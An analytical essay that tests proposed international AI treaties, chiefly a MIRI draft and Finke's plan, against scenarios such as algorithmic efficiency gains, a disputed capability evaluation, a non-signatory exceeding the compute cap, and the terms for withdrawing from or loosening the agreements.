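Finke's plan has no procedure for this surprise, because its conditions only raise the cap and it doesn't restrict research. A could ask the other parties to amend the agreement, or it could leave after giving four months' notice. It is a little unfair to expect more from a paper about relaxing limits. But even if algorithms improved at only 3× a year, a fixed cap would become 243 times looser over the five-year term.

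Aarne and Petrie are less worried about efficiency gains. They argue that whoever has the most compute will benefit from the same advances, stay ahead and be able to build defences against weaker models. That may be right if the leaders keep advancing, but the MIRI draft would stop them from advancing.

### A disputed evaluation

Suppose the technical body tests a model that B's laboratory trained within the limits, and concludes that the model can break into well-defended networks. B objects that the testers misconfigured the network, as AISI did with one of its routers.

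Under the draft, the technical body chooses the test and its own officials run it. Article XIII allows the body to give the parties a summary of the results, but Article X requires it to give the United States and China everything it generates, unfiltered. A could cite Article X to demand the full logs, and B could cite Article XIII to keep them confidential. The draft does not specify which article prevails.

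The technical body could pause similar training runs for as long as it considered necessary, and the Director-General could lower the cap. B could veto both measures without showing that anything was wrong with the test. France would not be on the Council at first, so if the model were French, France would have no veto, unlike China or the United States in the same position. The draft also gives France no right to a repeat test.

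Even without a veto, the technical body seems to have no express power to stop people using a finished model that complied with the limits. The draft focuses on training because controlling how models are used would require more intrusive measures. The Director-General may publish details of a test if this might reduce the chance of human extinction, and public pressure could be more effective than a formal order.

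In Finke's plan, the result would have no formal effect during the first five years, but A could treat it as an extraordinary event and give notice. Later, the new organisation would judge whether the conditions for relaxing the cap had been met. The paper does not specify the organisation's voting rule or standard of proof, or what a party could do if it thought a test was faulty.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would put the burden of proof on the developer, so an inconclusive test would count against B's laboratory. But Scholefield and colleagues note that the institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries. The institutes would then have to accept one another's results, so A would be relying on B's institute to report honestly on B's model. At the time of the review, China had no official institute, though five Chinese organisations did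 similar work between them.

### A breakthrough outside the agreement

The last surprise comes from C, a state that never signed. A learns that C has trained a model far above the cap.

Article XII of the draft lets any party act on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. Article II presumes that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the party taking action doesn't have to prove the developer's intent. In 1938, Britain had to improvise a similar presumption about Japan's battleships.

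A should normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. In an emergency it could go straight to sabotaging C's computers, seizing its chips or bombing its data centres. It would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, though it could delay publication until it was safe. The Council would then review whether the action was necessary and proportionate. Since the Council decides by consensus, A could presumably block a finding against itself.

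The other parties promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation, but C has made no such promise. The draft justifies the attack under the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to armed attacks. Many governments would probably reject that justification for bombing a data centre that had harmed nobody.

The draft has no escape clause that would let A and B train larger models to catch up with C. They could raise the cap together, but the draft's response to a rival's breakthrough is to stop the rival. This fits its premise that superintelligence would be a catastrophe whoever built it. Stopping C would help little if its breakthrough was an algorithm that had already spread to other countries.

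A would have fewer options against B. A surprise inspection needs the Council's consensus, so B could block one on its own territory. The draft therefore gives a veto to the two states most likely to need inspecting. Scher and colleagues took the idea of surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a single state cannot block an inspection.

Finke designed the withdrawal clause around a state like C. In the example, C obtains enough chips for a run at the cap and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so A could give notice when C started building and be free to respond when C finished. Four months is a relatively short notice period, at the 28th percentile among the 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author studied.

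The timing leaves no margin for A to discover the construction late. It also assumes a cap high enough that C would need a large new data centre to reach it. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, and C might already own that many chips. The paper leaves open whether the other parties would still be bound after A left. If no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

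### Too hard to leave, or too easy to loosen?

The MIRI draft sets much stricter terms for withdrawal. During the twelve-month notice period, the departing state must give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still attack its AI facilities if they have credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence. A state that left because C had overtaken it would therefore have no means of catching up.

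Critics have asked why a superpower would give up so much power with no way of getting it back. One author replied, admitting little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms and expecting governments to negotiate them heavily. The author mainly argued that leaders would sign only if they were already very worried about superintelligence. A state would then choose between supervised access to AI chips inside the agreement and either no access or the risk of sabotage outside it.

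This is a reasonable answer for smaller countries, but less so for the United States and China. If one of them decided to leave, the other would have to persuade a nuclear power to dismantle its data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. Such switches would make the penalty for leaving more credible, but one false alarm could destroy a large part of a country's computing capacity.

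The opposite worry is that governments under pressure from industry will find it too easy to raise the limits. Scher and colleagues describe their agreement as "resilient to short-term pressures" because loosening it requires consensus. This requirement protects the agreement if one government changes its mind, but not if both do. The other parties may suggest amendments but cannot vote on those the Council adopts.

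The technical body can also exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work that the Director-General considers safe, even when they exceed the cap. Each exemption might be sensible, but together they could make the cap much weaker.

The draft also does not prevent emergency changes from loosening limits. If the Director-General raised the cap for thirty days, perhaps so that A and B could respond to C, ten thousand chips at the speed above could complete a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP before the change lapsed. Both countries' inspectors would have to approve the run, which is a valuable safeguard. A rule that emergency changes may only tighten limits would still be simple to add.

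Aarne and Petrie discuss a rule that works the other way, a "ratchet" under which restrictions on chips could only become looser. It would reassure chip owners that nobody could impose abusive restrictions on them later. Aarne and Petrie consider the ratchet unsuitable in many cases, because governments may want to begin with loose restrictions and tighten them if evidence of danger grows.
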